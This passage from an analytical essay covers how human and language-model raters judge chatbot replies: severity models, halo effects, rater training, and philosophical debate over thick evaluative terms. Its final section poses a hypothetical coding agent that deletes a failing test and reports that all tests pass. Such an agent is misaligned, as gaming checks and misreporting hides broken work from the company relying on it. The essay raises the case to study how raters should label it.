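where P is the probability that the rater says yes. For longer scales, the same formula applies to each step up the scale, with an extra term for how hard it is to reach that step. Letting this term vary between raters also reveals who avoids the ends of the scale.

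Suppose Ana and Ben both rate a set of equally good replies on "is a good answer". Ana says yes 73% of the time and Ben 50%. The log odds are 1 and 0, so Ben's severity is one unit higher. Ana then passes 73% of chatbot X's replies, while Ben passes 62% of chatbot Y's. The model rates Y higher despite its lower pass rate, because it adjusts for Ben's severity. With Ana's severity and the item's difficulty set to zero, X's quality is 1.0 and Y's is 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, so Ana would have passed about 82% of Y's replies. This correction is possible only because Ana and Ben rated some of the same replies. Without that overlap, Ben's lower pass rate could mean either that he is stricter or that Y's replies are worse.

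Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied such a model to the ratings that 15 people had given OpenAI's summaries. In the raw averages, a language model trained without human feedback ranked above the ones trained with it. After the correction, two language models trained on human feedback ranked first, ahead of summaries written by people. An unusually severe rater who kept to the middle of the scale had scored summaries from one of these two models.

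The new ranking is tentative because the researchers had to fit the Rasch model separately for each summarising system, and separate fits may not share a common scale. They describe the work as a proof of concept. Correcting for severity would change little in HealthBench, where the physicians' general strictness explained only 2.4% of the variation. The method also cannot be used to determine whose standard is right. If every rater is too lenient about missing warnings, that leniency becomes the model's baseline.

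### Halo in grader models

A Rasch model can also help detect a halo effect. It predicts the score each rater will give each reply on each item, and the residual is the actual score minus the predicted one. Suppose a rater scores one reply a point above the prediction for both clarity and accuracy, and another reply a point below for both. If this happens often, the residuals for the two items will correlate, which is a sign of a halo effect unless clearer replies also tend to be more accurate.

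Sunkavalli (2026) used this method in *LLM Judges as Raters*, an August 2026 audit of 12 language models that graded 2,377 student essays, and reported that the models had very different standards. On Brazilian essays scored from 0 to 1,000, the most lenient model's scores averaged 219 points higher than the most severe model's, although all 12 models had similar correlations with human scores (0.47 to 0.56). Upgrading from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered the scores by 133 points.

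The first comparison suggested that the models had more halo than trained people, with an average leftover correlation of 0.26 against 0.15. But it set models grading Portuguese essays against people grading English ones on different criteria. Sunkavalli then had models score the same English essays as the trained raters, on the same traits:

| Essay set | Models (median) | Less halo-prone human | More halo-prone human |
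|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.59 |

This reversed the result, and no model had more halo than the more halo-prone human on either set. Sunkavalli considers this check the better estimate but still regards the question as open, partly because the measure is unstable. The same human raters had correlations of 0.00 to 0.26 when analysed without the models.

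Asking a model about each criterion in a separate call roughly halved the median correlation, from 0.31 to 0.16. This is easier to do with grader models than with human raters, who can get bored of rereading an essay. Repeating the same call made scores more consistent but left each model's bias in place.

### Raters who disagree with themselves

Two people can also disagree because neither has a settled answer. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found 683 pairs of ratings in PRISM where the same person had rated nearly the same thing twice. In 20% of the pairs, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points on the 100-point scale. One participant gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to identical exchanges in which a "Hello" was answered with a greeting and an offer of help.

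The researchers see this as a sign that the participant had no real preference about greetings. But PRISM's participants often rated several models' answers to the same message, so a simpler explanation in some cases may be that an ordinary greeting deserved a lower score beside a better one.

They also examined PluriHarms, whose participants rated how harmful requests were. For pairs of requests with the same meaning but different wording, 16.7% of participants' ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another version of it.

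Removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. More consistent raters also rated harm 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases results towards leniency. But someone who gives almost every request 100 will look both consistent and severe, which could explain part of the link. The researchers leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would produce better models.

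All these ratings are evaluative, so they can't show whether descriptive ratings are more stable. Ratings of a simple description like "contains a greeting" almost certainly would be, but ratings of harder descriptions may not be. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined breast biopsies with atypical cells repeated their earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time. No physician in the HealthBench data judged the same case twice, so nobody knows how much of the disagreement in that data comes from physicians who would have answered differently a second time.

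In the smaller *Contrastive ESA* experiment, translators' scores differed from their own earlier scores by 5.5 to 5.9 points and from other translators' scores by 13.4 to 15.9 points. This suggests that each translator had a fairly stable personal standard, although translators may have recognised translations they had already scored.

### Agreement on the wrong answer

Raters agree more on some items simply because those items are easier. HealthBench's physicians disagreed on 25.8% of cases involving criteria about emergency referrals and 19.2% of those about hedging, even though a referral to emergency care sounds easier to observe than suitable hedging. The criteria applied to different conversations, and the emergencies may have been harder to recognise. A fair comparison would need descriptive and evaluative items about the same replies, with similar proportions of yes answers.

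When some answers are much more common than others, a high overall agreement rate can also hide a serious weakness. When Rao and Callison-Burch had Gemini classify the length of chatbot replies, it matched the reference labels 81% of the time. But it recognised only 14% of the replies labelled as too long, so it would be little help to a developer who wanted to discourage them.

Raters also agree more when they make the same mistakes. Suppose two raters each judge correctly whether a feature is present in 80% of replies. If their mistakes are unrelated, they agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of replies. If they always make the same mistakes, they agree on every reply but are still right on only 80%. A confident tone, for example, could lead both raters to miss the same false statement. Similarly, two groups of translation raters who overlook the same subtle errors will agree more with each other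 than with a more careful group.

Strict definitions can also produce agreement about the wrong thing. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) recounts a project at the University of California, Los Angeles, that sorted television programmes by how violent they were. The researchers worked hard to make their coders agree and succeeded, but *America's Funniest Home Videos* ended up in the same category as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

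Kraus and Kroll recommend relying on people's ordinary understanding of subjective concepts instead of defining every detail. A developer who kept only the items with the highest kappas could repeat the television project's mistake, for instance by replacing "explains the bleeding risk clearly" with "contains the word 'bleeding'". Raters would agree almost perfectly on the new item, but reply C would pass even though it mentions bleeding and then calls ibuprofen safe.

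## Training raters to observe before they judge

A developer who wants better reports from raters can rewrite the items or train the raters. Most research on training raters comes from staff appraisal, medical examinations and food tasting. Some training programmes in these fields teach raters to report what happened before deciding how good it was, as descriptive items require.

### What trainees do

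*Behavioural observation training* teaches people to record what they see separately from what they conclude. HOOU's *Using the O R C E Method*, an open online course, divides the work into observing, recalling, classifying and evaluating. Trainees prepare a sheet with space for who did what and when. While watching, they write quotations and neutral descriptions of gestures, then classify and evaluate these notes only afterwards. A trainee who read the long warfarin reply this way would write "says the two drugs raise the risk of serious bleeding" and "tells the user to ask a pharmacist", and would leave out "responsible" and "a bit wordy".

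*Teaching raters to see* (Setnik, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes each stage of a programme that taught three experienced medical instructors to rate a technique for discussing a trainee's actions after a simulation exercise. An instructor using the technique names a topic, says what they saw the trainee do, gives their own view of it and asks an open question.

The raters began with about two hours of online practice. They heard a recording of a single element, such as naming the topic, and chose an emoji to rate it. The program immediately showed whether experts agreed and why, and the raters could try again. They then rated complete examples, one element at a time. Next, they rated 22 recordings on their own, each between 30 seconds and two minutes long. Most of these came from real training sessions. Finally, they met the experts to discuss the recordings that produced the most disagreement,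 and reached consensus on 20 of the 22.

The meeting was meant to find out why raters disagreed. Two raters might have chosen different phrases as the one that named the topic, which is a disagreement about description. Or they might have chosen the same phrase but scored it differently, which is a disagreement about evaluation. An AI developer could hold similar meetings to find out which kind of disagreement an item produces.

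The intraclass correlation between the raters' scores and the experts' was 0.59 in one round and 0.66 in the next. But Setnik and colleagues did not test the raters before the training, so we don't know how much they learned. One rater's scores correlated at only about 0.25 with the experts' scores, which correlated at 0.91 with each other.

*Frame-of-reference training* gives raters a shared standard, which they learn from examples that experts have already scored. Cesare and Dickinson (1995), in *The Effects of Rater Training and Practice and Feedback*, used it to teach students to rate videotaped role-play interviews on problem analysis, problem solution and sensitivity. A session for four to six people took about three and a half hours:

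1. The trainer defined each of the three qualities, and the group discussed them.
2. The trainer read out every behaviour on a checklist and discussed how to interpret it.
3. The trainer went through examples of outstanding, average and poor behaviour, explaining why each belonged at its point on a five-point scale.
4. The group watched a demonstration interview.
5. Some groups then rated one or three practice interviews. The trainer gave them the experts' scores and pointed out the behaviours that justified each score.

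This training partly teaches raters to describe, since they learn which behaviours to look for, but its main purpose is to teach them how much each behaviour is worth. In decomposed feedback, the combination rule would determine that instead.

Cesare and Dickinson randomly assigned 99 students to frame-of-reference training, to a version in which an expert also described their thoughts while watching, or to brief instructions alone. The next day, everyone rated seven interviews. Standard frame-of-reference training produced the most accurate ratings, but hearing the expert think aloud most reduced the number of behaviours students missed on the checklist. Neither version changed how often they reported behaviours that had not occurred. So the training that most improves people's evaluations may not be the best way to improve their descriptions.

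Cesare and Dickinson found that extra practice with feedback did not help with either task, but they had only 33 people at each level of practice, so they could easily have missed a moderate benefit. *Rater training*, a later study with a more rigorous control group, found that repeated practice ratings did improve accuracy.

### Learning about errors without rating better

An older approach, *rater error training*, warns raters about common faults such as leniency, the halo effect and giving everyone a middling score. *Improving the Accuracy of Performance Evaluations* (Hedge, 1982) compared it with training in observation and training in decision-making. Supervisors who received the error training made fewer of these errors, but their ratings became less accurate. Observation and decision-making training made supervisors' ratings more accurate but did not reduce the errors.

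Researchers usually infer rating errors such as the halo effect from patterns in the scores, so training can remove the pattern while making the scores less correct. Suppose a reply deserves 5 for clarity and 5 for accuracy. A rater who has just learned about the halo effect might give it 5 and 3 to keep the scores apart. The scores would then show less sign of the halo effect, but the accuracy score would be wrong.

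Rosales Sánchez, Díaz-Cabrera and Hernández-Fernaud (2019), in *Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?*, gave psychology students different kinds of training and tested them before it, just after it and a month later. The students answered a quiz about rating errors and rated an office worker they had seen on video. They also watched a short film and reported which of 155 events had taken place in it, 40 of which had not. These are the averages before the training and a month after it:

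| Training | Knowledge of rating errors (0 to 10) | Distance from experts' rating of the worker's tasks | Score for observing the film (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame-of-reference | 3.1 → 4.0 | 0.6 → 0.2 | 4.5 → 6.2 |
| Observation | 3.0 → 4.4 | 0.9 → 0.9 | 5.0 → 6.4 |
| Rating errors | 2.7 → 7.4 | 0.7 → 0.8 | 4.1 → 6.3 |
| All three | 4.5 → 8.2 | 0.6 → 0.3 | 4.8 → 6.4 |
| None | 3.5 → 4.3 | 0.9 → 0.8 | 4.8 → 6.6 |

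Students who learned about rating errors knew far more about them afterwards but rated the worker no more accurately. Observation training did not make ratings more accurate either, nor did it improve observation more than no training did. Every group, including the untrained students, got better at reporting the film's events, probably because they all saw the same film three times.

The groups had only 15 to 19 students each, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of observation training. The students also joined groups according to their timetables rather than at random. Frame-of-reference training may have succeeded only by making students stricter. The experts gave the worker 4.9 out of 9, and all the groups started higher, at 5.4 to 5.8, so stricter ratings would be closer to the experts' even if the students were no better at telling good work from bad.

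In a second experiment, with 42 employees, those who had all three kinds of training rated the worker's tasks more accurately than those who had none.

### How large the effects are

Researchers usually report the benefit of training as

d = (average accuracy with training − average accuracy without it) / standard deviation

Woehr and Huffcutt (1994), in *Rater training for performance appraisal*, combined the existing studies of rater training. According to Rosales Sánchez and colleagues, Woehr and Huffcutt found that observation training improved rating accuracy by d = 0.77 and observation accuracy by d = 0.49. If accuracy follows a bell curve, the average trained rater would rate more accurately than about 78% of untrained raters and observe more accurately than about 69% of them.

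These figures suggest that people who learn to observe also judge better, which is encouraging for decomposed feedback. But as Rosales Sánchez and colleagues note, researchers have seldom studied observation training, so the estimates rest on little evidence. Oddly, the training improved ratings more than it improved observation. The difference could be chance, or the programmes may also have taught something about standards.

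For frame-of-reference training, the 1994 estimate was 0.83. Roch, Woehr and Mishra (2012) drew on more than four times as many studies in *Rater training revisited* and estimated it at 0.50. Their update did not cover observation training. If the estimate for observation training shrank in the same proportion, it would fall from 0.77 to about 0.46, but this is only a guess.

Roch and colleagues also found that the benefit depends on how researchers measure accuracy. Differential accuracy, which reflects how well a rater tells people apart on each quality, was among the measures that improved most. This is encouraging for AI training, which depends more on whether raters can tell better replies from worse ones than on whether their average score is right.

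Nearly all of these studies measure the accuracy of an evaluative rating by how closely it matches the experts' rating. Frame-of-reference training teaches raters the experts' standard and then tests them against it, so it can succeed even if the standard is poor. A test of observation can avoid this problem, because whether an event happened in a film doesn't depend on the experts' standard.

### Medical examiners

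In many medical schools, examiners score students on a series of simulated tasks, such as examining a patient's leg or explaining how to use an inhaler. *Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations* (Thampy, Callanan and colleagues, 2026) reviews 20 studies of efforts to make these scores more consistent. Nearly all the efforts used frame-of-reference training, and the reviewers classed none as observation training.

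The results were mixed. The largest study was a randomised trial of 171 examiners at 12 medical schools. Before scoring, some of them spent 35 minutes watching an excellent and a borderline performance, reading explanations of the correct scores and discussing them. This did not improve their accuracy overall, but it made their scores for a borderline performance more accurate and brought the examiners with the most unusual scores closer to the rest.

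Smaller studies have had mixed results. In one, 36 physiotherapists either took part in two online discussions of scored examples or had the scoring form explained to them. The discussion group was more accurate, and still was a month later, although physiotherapists who were accurate from the start did not benefit. In another, doctors who attended a 90-minute workshop became stricter but no more accurate. In a 1980 study, examiners received checklists and up to two and a half hours of training, but their agreement had not improved significantly two months later.

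Thampy and colleagues could not say which kind of training works best, because almost all the studies they reviewed had tested the same kind. None of the studies looked at refresher courses, and only one examined whether training changed how examiners behaved, such as whether they prompted students, as well as the scores they gave. The reviewers also found too little detail to tell whether the benefit depends on the task or on the scoring form. They warn that examiner training could become a ritual that schools perform because everyone expects it.

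Kogan, Hatala and colleagues (2017) are more positive about training people who watch students treat real patients. In *The do’s, don’ts and don’t knows of direct observation of clinical skills*, they recommend this training and warn schools not to assume that a good rating form makes it unnecessary. They rated the evidence for both pieces of advice as moderate.

### Checklists and overall ratings

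Examiners who assess medical students may fill in a checklist of what the student did, give an overall rating, or do both. A checklist resembles a set of descriptive items with a rule for combining them, because the examiner ticks what happened and someone else has already decided how much each item counts.

Checklists suit tasks with explicit steps. Thampy and colleagues point out that physical examinations and procedures tend to have such steps. A conversation with a patient can go well in several different ways, so examiners more often give it an overall rating. When they disagree about that rating, some of the disagreement may reflect legitimate differences in what they value. One study the reviewers cite found that training made examiners more accurate on a physical examination but not on communication tasks. This fits the idea that it is easier to train people to describe than to agree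 in their judgments, though the tasks also differed in other ways.

Overall ratings can also become more consistent. In a set of pharmacy examinations, the organisers had examiners practise on a trial examination, discuss role-plays of different standards and use a simpler form for overall ratings. Agreement improved for both the checklists and the overall ratings. The organisers made these changes together, so it is unclear which of them helped.

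A checklist can produce a worse ranking than an overall rating even when examiners fill it in perfectly. Suppose a task about chest pain gives one point for each of 20 questions. A student who asks all 20 from memory scores 20, while an experienced cardiologist who asks only the 6 that matter and reaches the right diagnosis scores 6. Every examiner would tick the same boxes, yet an expert giving an overall rating would prefer the cardiologist. More training for examiners would not help, because the scoring rule counts every question equally.

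A rule that gives a chatbot's reply a point for every warning would favour a reply with ten warnings over one that gives the single warning a user on warfarin needs. An expert's overall rating would be a useful check on such a rule. Translation raters using the ESA method similarly mark errors and then score the whole text.

### Panels that describe and consumers who judge

Food researchers often have a small trained panel describe the products and a much larger group of untrained consumers rate how much they like them. *Descriptive sensory analysis and consumer preferences of bean sauces* (Byarugaba, Nabubuya and Muyonga, 2020) used this procedure with five sauces made from differently processed beans.

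The ten panellists were chosen from people who ate beans at least twice a week and had passed tests of their sense of taste. In one test, a person tries three samples, two of them identical, and has to pick the odd one out. The panel then trained for 32 hours, in two-hour sessions twice a week for eight weeks.

The panellists tasted the sauces and agreed on 14 terms for the differences between them, such as "lumpiness" and "burnt aroma", along with definitions and physical examples. Lumpiness meant the amount of ball-like structures in the sauce, whatever their size, and a particular millet and soya porridge represented 15 on the scale. For saltiness, a 0.2% salt solution represented 2 and a 1.5% solution represented 15. Anyone whose rating differed from the panel's average by more than 10% tasted the samples again and adjusted their ratings until the panel agreed.

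In the actual test, each panellist worked alone and marked the strength of each property on a 15-centimetre line, repeating the test on three consecutive days. A group of 120 consumers rated the sauces from "dislike extremely" to "like extremely". Byarugaba and colleagues used a regression to relate these ratings to the panel's descriptions. Consumers preferred browner sauces and disliked lumpy ones.

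Consumers also preferred sauces with a burnt aroma and aftertaste. A panel scoring quality might have marked those sauces down, because "burnt" sounds like a criticism. These panellists reported only how strong the burnt aroma and aftertaste were, so their ratings didn't hide the consumers' preference.

The regression is weak evidence about what people like in a sauce. It used only five sauces, with 15 measurements for each, so many different sets of weights would have fitted the consumers' ratings. An AI developer could avoid this problem by using thousands of replies.

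The physical examples may be the most useful part of the method for AI training. NVIDIA's raters had to decide how much detail counted as a 3 for verbosity. A developer could show them a reply that counts as a 3, as the panel did with its porridge. Making panellists adjust their ratings towards the average is riskier, because the average may be wrong. A salt solution of known strength is a better standard because it doesn't depend on the panel's opinion.

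### What AI developers do with their labellers

AI developers usually combine screening, instructions and feedback, which makes it hard to tell what each contributes. For InstructGPT, OpenAI chose contractors with a screening test, trained them for the project, wrote detailed instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. It also hired a second group from the same suppliers without screening them, to see whether other people would like the model's outputs. Screened contractors agreed with each other on 73% of comparisons, and unscreened contractors on 77%.

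So there is no sign that the screening made contractors agree more about which output was better. It may have had other benefits that the rate of agreement on rankings doesn't measure, since the test also covered how well applicants recognised and responded to sensitive content.

Agreement among raters rose sharply during the HelpSteer2 project. The increase probably came partly from clearer guidelines and partly from removing raters who often disagreed with the others, but the published figures don't separate the two.

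Written instructions alone can raise agreement considerably, as detailed guidelines did in the hate speech experiment by Röttger and colleagues. The translators also became more consistent with a fuller tutorial, and neither group needed the many hours of practice that a tasting panel gets.

All of these results concern agreement. To find out whether training makes labellers more accurate, a developer would have to test them on replies with known features, such as a deliberately inserted contradiction. The developer should count missed features and false reports separately, as Cesare and Dickinson did, because training may reduce only one of them.

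### Keeping 12 raters out of 80

Selecting raters can raise agreement even if the raters learn nothing. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (Bannò, Knill and Gales, 2026) used a public collection of 140 English essays, nearly all by Asian learners. Eighty trained raters had each scored every essay overall and then on ten separate qualities.

To find consistent raters, the researchers fitted a Rasch model, which separates a rater's strictness from the quality of the work, to each of the 11 sets of scores. They then measured how far each rater's scores strayed from the model's predictions, with 1 meaning about as much as expected. They kept the 12 of 80 raters whose values were between 0.5 and 1.5 on all 11 sets, which excluded anyone who was erratic or suspiciously predictable.

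| Quality | Agreement among all 80 | Agreement among the 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.297 | 0.579 |
| Intelligibility | 0.270 | 0.531 |
| Accuracy | 0.278 | 0.505 |
| Logicality | 0.237 | 0.499 |
| Involvement | 0.172 | 0.409 |

Agreement, measured here by Krippendorff's alpha, roughly doubled, but the increase doesn't measure the effect of training, because all 80 raters had already been trained. If anything, an alpha of about 0.3 shows that trained raters can still disagree a lot.

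The increase may also overstate what a developer would gain. Bannò and colleagues chose the raters and measured their agreement on the same essays, so some of the 12 may have passed partly by luck. A fairer test would choose raters on half the essays and measure their agreement on the rest. The filter was also strict, because raters had to pass on all 11 sets of scores. About 15% did, as would be expected if each rater had an independent 84% chance of passing on each set. Many of the rejected raters may therefore have been acceptable on most qualities.

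Averaging is another way to deal with inconsistent raters. If their errors are unrelated and alpha behaves like an intraclass correlation, the reliability of an average of k raters is

k × alpha / (1 + (k − 1) × alpha)

By this formula, the average score from three or four unselected raters is about as reliable as the score of one selected rater. The average of all 80 would have a reliability of 0.97, slightly higher than the 0.94 for the 12 selected raters. Selection is therefore most useful when a developer can afford only one or two ratings per reply. It is expensive at first, because a developer would have to test almost seven people for each one it kept, but the selected raters could then rate thousands of replies.

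The overall score had the highest agreement both before and after selection. Splitting the judgment into ten qualities again did not make raters agree more, although those qualities were also evaluative. A filter like this one would be better suited to descriptive items, where a rater who disagrees with the others is probably mistaken. For evaluative items, it can remove people with unusual but reasonable views. The essay collection deliberately included raters with different first languages and occupations, and filtering for consistency may have reduced that variety.

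### Applying this to chatbot replies

Observation training was designed for events that a rater sees once. A supervisor has to remember what an employee did last week, and an examiner can't ask a student to repeat a conversation. Someone rating a chatbot can reread the reply, so practice in taking notes and remembering details should help less. It may still help with long conversations or recordings of an AI agent working through hundreds of steps.

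Chatbot raters more often fail because they don't check what they read. The crowdworkers who missed most of the factual errors in confident replies had the text in front of them. Learning to separate observation from inference wouldn't help them judge whether ibuprofen is safe to take with warfarin. They would need medical knowledge, or the time and habit of looking things up, and none of the training programmes above was designed to provide these.

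Frame-of-reference training should carry over better where a developer wants raters to apply its own policy, because the developer can decide what the correct scores are. Judging by the clinical trials, the benefits would probably still be modest and mostly limited to borderline cases. Many of those trials prepared examiners for a single task they were about to score repeatedly, whereas chatbot raters may see a medical question, a poem and a piece of code within an hour, so they would have to learn standards that apply across subjects. Developers would also need to replace the training examples regularly, since a newer model's borderline replies may not resemble an older one's.

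If the developer instead wants to know what the public values, training people in the developer's standards would defeat the purpose. The tasting studies offer a better model. A developer could train a small group to report features accurately, using examples with known answers, and ask a large, representative group of untrained people which replies they prefer. Each bean taster trained for 32 hours. Giving a large workforce of contractors that much training would be expensive, but training a panel of ten would cost much less, and the panel's reports could be used to test and correct a grader model.

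## Tasks in which description already involves evaluation

A panel can learn to report a reply's length or whether it names a drug interaction. Teaching a panel to report whether a reply is condescending is harder, because the word both describes and criticises the reply. Words that do both, such as "condescending" and "manipulative", are called thick terms. Thin terms, such as "good" and "wrong", evaluate something while saying very little about what it is like.

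Suppose the user on warfarin mentions being a nurse, and the chatbot begins by explaining what a blood thinner is. One rater calls this condescending and another thinks it is harmless background, though neither has missed anything in the explanation.

A developer could replace "condescending" with a more neutral item, such as "explains something the user evidently knows", and put the negative judgment in the combination rule. Philosophers have debated since the 1980s whether such a replacement can cover the same cases as the original word.

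### Can a thick term be split?

John McDowell argued in 1981 that some thick terms have no neutral replacement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* sets out the argument in three steps, which look like this for "condescending":

1. If the term splits into an evaluation and a value-free description that covers exactly the same replies, then someone could learn to pick out condescending replies, including new kinds, without understanding why anybody minds them.
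2. Nobody could learn to do that.
3. So the term doesn't split in this way.

McDowell supports the second step with a thought experiment about an outsider who watches a community apply its word for some virtue but never tries to understand what the community admires. McDowell doubts that the outsider could predict which new actions people would use the word for. One possible reason is that the actions it covers have nothing in common except the evaluation. For example, defining a basic term for an expert, praising an adult for an easy task and saying "don't worry about the details" can all be condescending, but it is hard to name a neutral feature they share.

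Bernard Williams, who introduced the labels "thick" and "thin" in 1985, drew on McDowell to argue that a thick term may have no neutral equivalent, so people have to grasp its point to use it. Hilary Putnam's example was "cruel". If it meant "causes deep suffering", surgeons who operated before anaesthesia would have been cruel. And someone who corrupts a talented youngster to stop them fulfilling their talent may be very cruel without causing any obvious pain. Putnam says, in a passage quoted by the Mises Review, that nobody can state the descriptive meaning of "cruel" "without using the word 'cruel' or a synonym".

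R. M. Hare rejected the second step. He argued that a person who doesn't value kindness can still recognise the qualities that others call kind and predict whom they will call kind next. Blomberg (2007), in *Disentangling The Thick Concept Argument*, objects that Hare assumes "kind" has a separate descriptive sense, which is the point in dispute. Hare's person also knows what other people esteem, whereas McDowell's outsider hasn't tried to find out. Hare and McDowell could therefore both accept that a rater who doesn't mind condescension can label it, as long as the rater understands why users mind it.

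McDowell's argument was an attack on non-cognitivism, the view that moral judgments express attitudes rather than beliefs. According to Blomberg, the attack also needs the premise that non-cognitivists can treat a moral term as a genuine concept only if it picks out a natural kind of thing. Simon Blackburn denies this premise, so non-cognitivism could survive even if the outsider fails. Blackburn also argues that people need to separate description from evaluation to criticise a thick term. Someone who objects to calling adult women "cute" has to be able to say which appearance the word picks out and then deny that that appearance deserves admiration.

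Elstein and Hurka (2009), in *From Thick to Thin*, accept the second step and reject the first. They think McDowell considered only the simplest way of splitting a term, in which the description alone determines which cases the term covers, and they offer two other ways.

Some evaluative terms specify only a general type of property. Someone who calls a distribution just, for example, is saying that it is good because of some property it has as a distribution, without saying which one. A person who thinks equal shares are just and a person who thinks people should get what they deserve share this concept, but they disagree about what makes a distribution good.

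In the second case, the description contains another evaluation. Courage involves accepting harm for the sake of goods that outweigh it. The Spartans at Thermopylae were courageous because Greek civilisation was worth defending, but somebody who dies to keep a nickel from a robber is foolhardy. Telling courage from foolhardiness requires judging what the goal was worth. The same analysis applies to Putnam's example if cruelty means causing some evil out of desire for it or indifference to it. The surgeons weren't cruel because they weren't indifferent to pain, and causing the loss of a great talent can be cruel because that loss is an evil.

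"Manipulative" fits these patterns well. Its descriptive part limits it to attempts to influence somebody, most of which are fine. The rest of its meaning is something like "by improper means", and whoever writes the rating guide has to decide whether that includes flattery, urgency or leaving out the other side of an argument. McDowell's supporters could reply that people decide which means are improper by asking which are manipulative. Elstein and Hurka find this order of explanation implausible for the virtues, but raters with a vague guide may well reason in this circular way.

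| View | What it suggests for a guide to "condescending" |
|---|---|
| McDowell, Williams and Putnam | Use many judged examples, and raters who understand why users mind |
| Hare | A list of features may be enough, even for raters who don't mind |
| Blackburn | Record the description separately, so that people can dispute the criticism |
| Elstein and Hurka | Describe the general type of behaviour, then decide openly which cases of it are bad |

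A list of five features that matched users' verdicts about condescension on 95% of a chatbot's current replies would be useful to a developer, even if it didn't fit every possible case. But training changes the replies. A model that loses reward for those five features may become condescending in a sixth way, and McDowell's argument is about such new cases. Developers could test whether the list still works by writing it from one model's replies and checking it against users' verdicts on the next model's.

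Some thick terms also make bad yes/no items because raters reject the values behind them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people who object to the sexual morality behind "chaste" are equally reluctant to say that someone is chaste or that they aren't. A rater with no religious beliefs may have the same problem with "Is this reply blasphemous?", since answering "no" can seem to accept the category. The item "Makes a joke about a religious figure" avoids the problem, although it covers different cases.

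### When blame changes the answer

Even a question without a thick term can draw evaluative answers. In 2003 the philosopher Joshua Knobe gave people in a Manhattan park a story in which a company's vice-president proposes a programme that will increase profits but also harm the environment. The chairman says he cares only about profit, not the environment, and approves it. When asked, 82% said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally. Other people read the same story with "help" in place of "harm", and only 23% of them said he had helped the environment intentionally.

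The chairman knew what would happen and cared only about profit in both stories, so the 59-point gap seems to come from the moral difference between harming and helping. Knobe concluded that moral judgment is part of how people apply the concept of intentional action.

Others disagree about what the gap means. Fred Adams and Annie Steadman suggested that people say "intentionally" because denying it would sound like excusing the chairman. Edouard Machery argued that people treat the harm as a downside the chairman accepts in return for profit, and found a similar pattern for morally neutral downsides, such as paying an extra dollar for a drink. When Steve Guglielmo and Bertram Malle let people choose among several descriptions, most said that the chairman had harmed the environment knowingly rather than intentionally.

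The last result is the most useful for designing forms. If the only options are "intentional" and "not intentional", some raters will probably choose "intentional" to record blame. Asking separately whether someone knew about an effect and whether they were aiming at it makes this less likely, especially if raters can also record their disapproval elsewhere.

Evaluation can shift descriptions in either direction. Balagopalan and colleagues found that people who knew the rule reported fewer forbidden features, whereas Knobe's participants were more likely to say "intentionally" when the effect was bad. A developer therefore can't correct for the influence of evaluation by adjusting every answer in the same direction.

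### Recognising evaluative language

Anyone who sorts checklist items into descriptive and evaluative ones has to recognise evaluative language, which people find difficult. For *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues, 2026), 24 linguistics students labelled sentences from 22 TED talks, with two students for each talk. They first decided whether a sentence was evaluative and, if it was, whether it expressed a feeling, judged a person's conduct or character, or assessed a thing. The students had studied the theory behind these categories for a semester. A linguist experienced in the theory labelled 440 of the sentences, as did three language models.

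The table gives the average agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha:

| Who labelled | Evaluative or not | Feeling | Judgment of a person | Assessment of a thing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two students | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Students and linguist | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Qwen and linguist | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Llama and linguist | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Mistral and linguist | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

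All of these figures are low. "We have knowledge" looks like a plain statement of fact, and one student labelled it that way, but the other student and the linguist took it as praise. For "I think it's been a weird 100 years", one student thought the speaker was assessing the century and the other thought the speaker was judging people.

The models agreed with the linguist more than the students did on all three kinds of evaluation. The comparison is a little unfair to the students, because their figure includes disagreement between the two of them. The reference labels also came from one person. On talks about entertainment, the students agreed comparatively well with each other but poorly with the linguist. Imamovic and colleagues suggest that the students may have made the same mistakes, but this is hard to confirm with only one linguist.

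The students weren't native speakers of English, and they didn't discuss their disagreements sentence by sentence, so trained professionals would probably do better. The instructions also didn't specify whether to label what a sentence states or what it implies. Still, the results fit those from HealthBench, where three much stronger models agreed only moderately about which criteria were normative. A developer who wants a purely descriptive checklist should have several people check each item for hidden evaluation.

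### An agent that deletes a test

Raters face the same problems on a larger scale with AI agents, because they have to judge a long series of actions. Suppose a company asks a coding agent to fix an error in how its online shop calculates delivery charges. The shop's software has 42 automated tests. The agent changes the calculation, deletes a test that checks for free delivery on orders over £50, runs the other 41 and reports that all tests pass.

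| Item | What a rater needs | Kind of rating |
|---|---|---|
| The agent deleted a test | The list of changed files | Descriptive |
| The test was failing when the agent deleted it | The output of earlier test runs | Descriptive |
| The agent's final message mentions the deletion | The message | Descriptive |
| The test was obsolete | Knowledge of what the shop now offers | Descriptive, but needs expertise |
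| The agent tampered with the tests | All of the above, and a view of what agents may do | Verdict |

If the shop ended free delivery last month, the test was obsolete and deleting it was probably part of the job. If the shop still offers free delivery, the agent may have broken that feature and deleted the test that would have shown it. The descriptions "deleted a test" and "all the remaining tests passed" are true in both cases.

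"Tampered" has the structure that Elstein and Hurka describe. It applies only to interference, and only when the interference is improper. A company can decide part of what counts as improper in advance, for instance by forbidding agents to delete any test without permission. "Deleted a test without permission" would then be close to a description, and the company would have made the value judgment when it wrote the policy.

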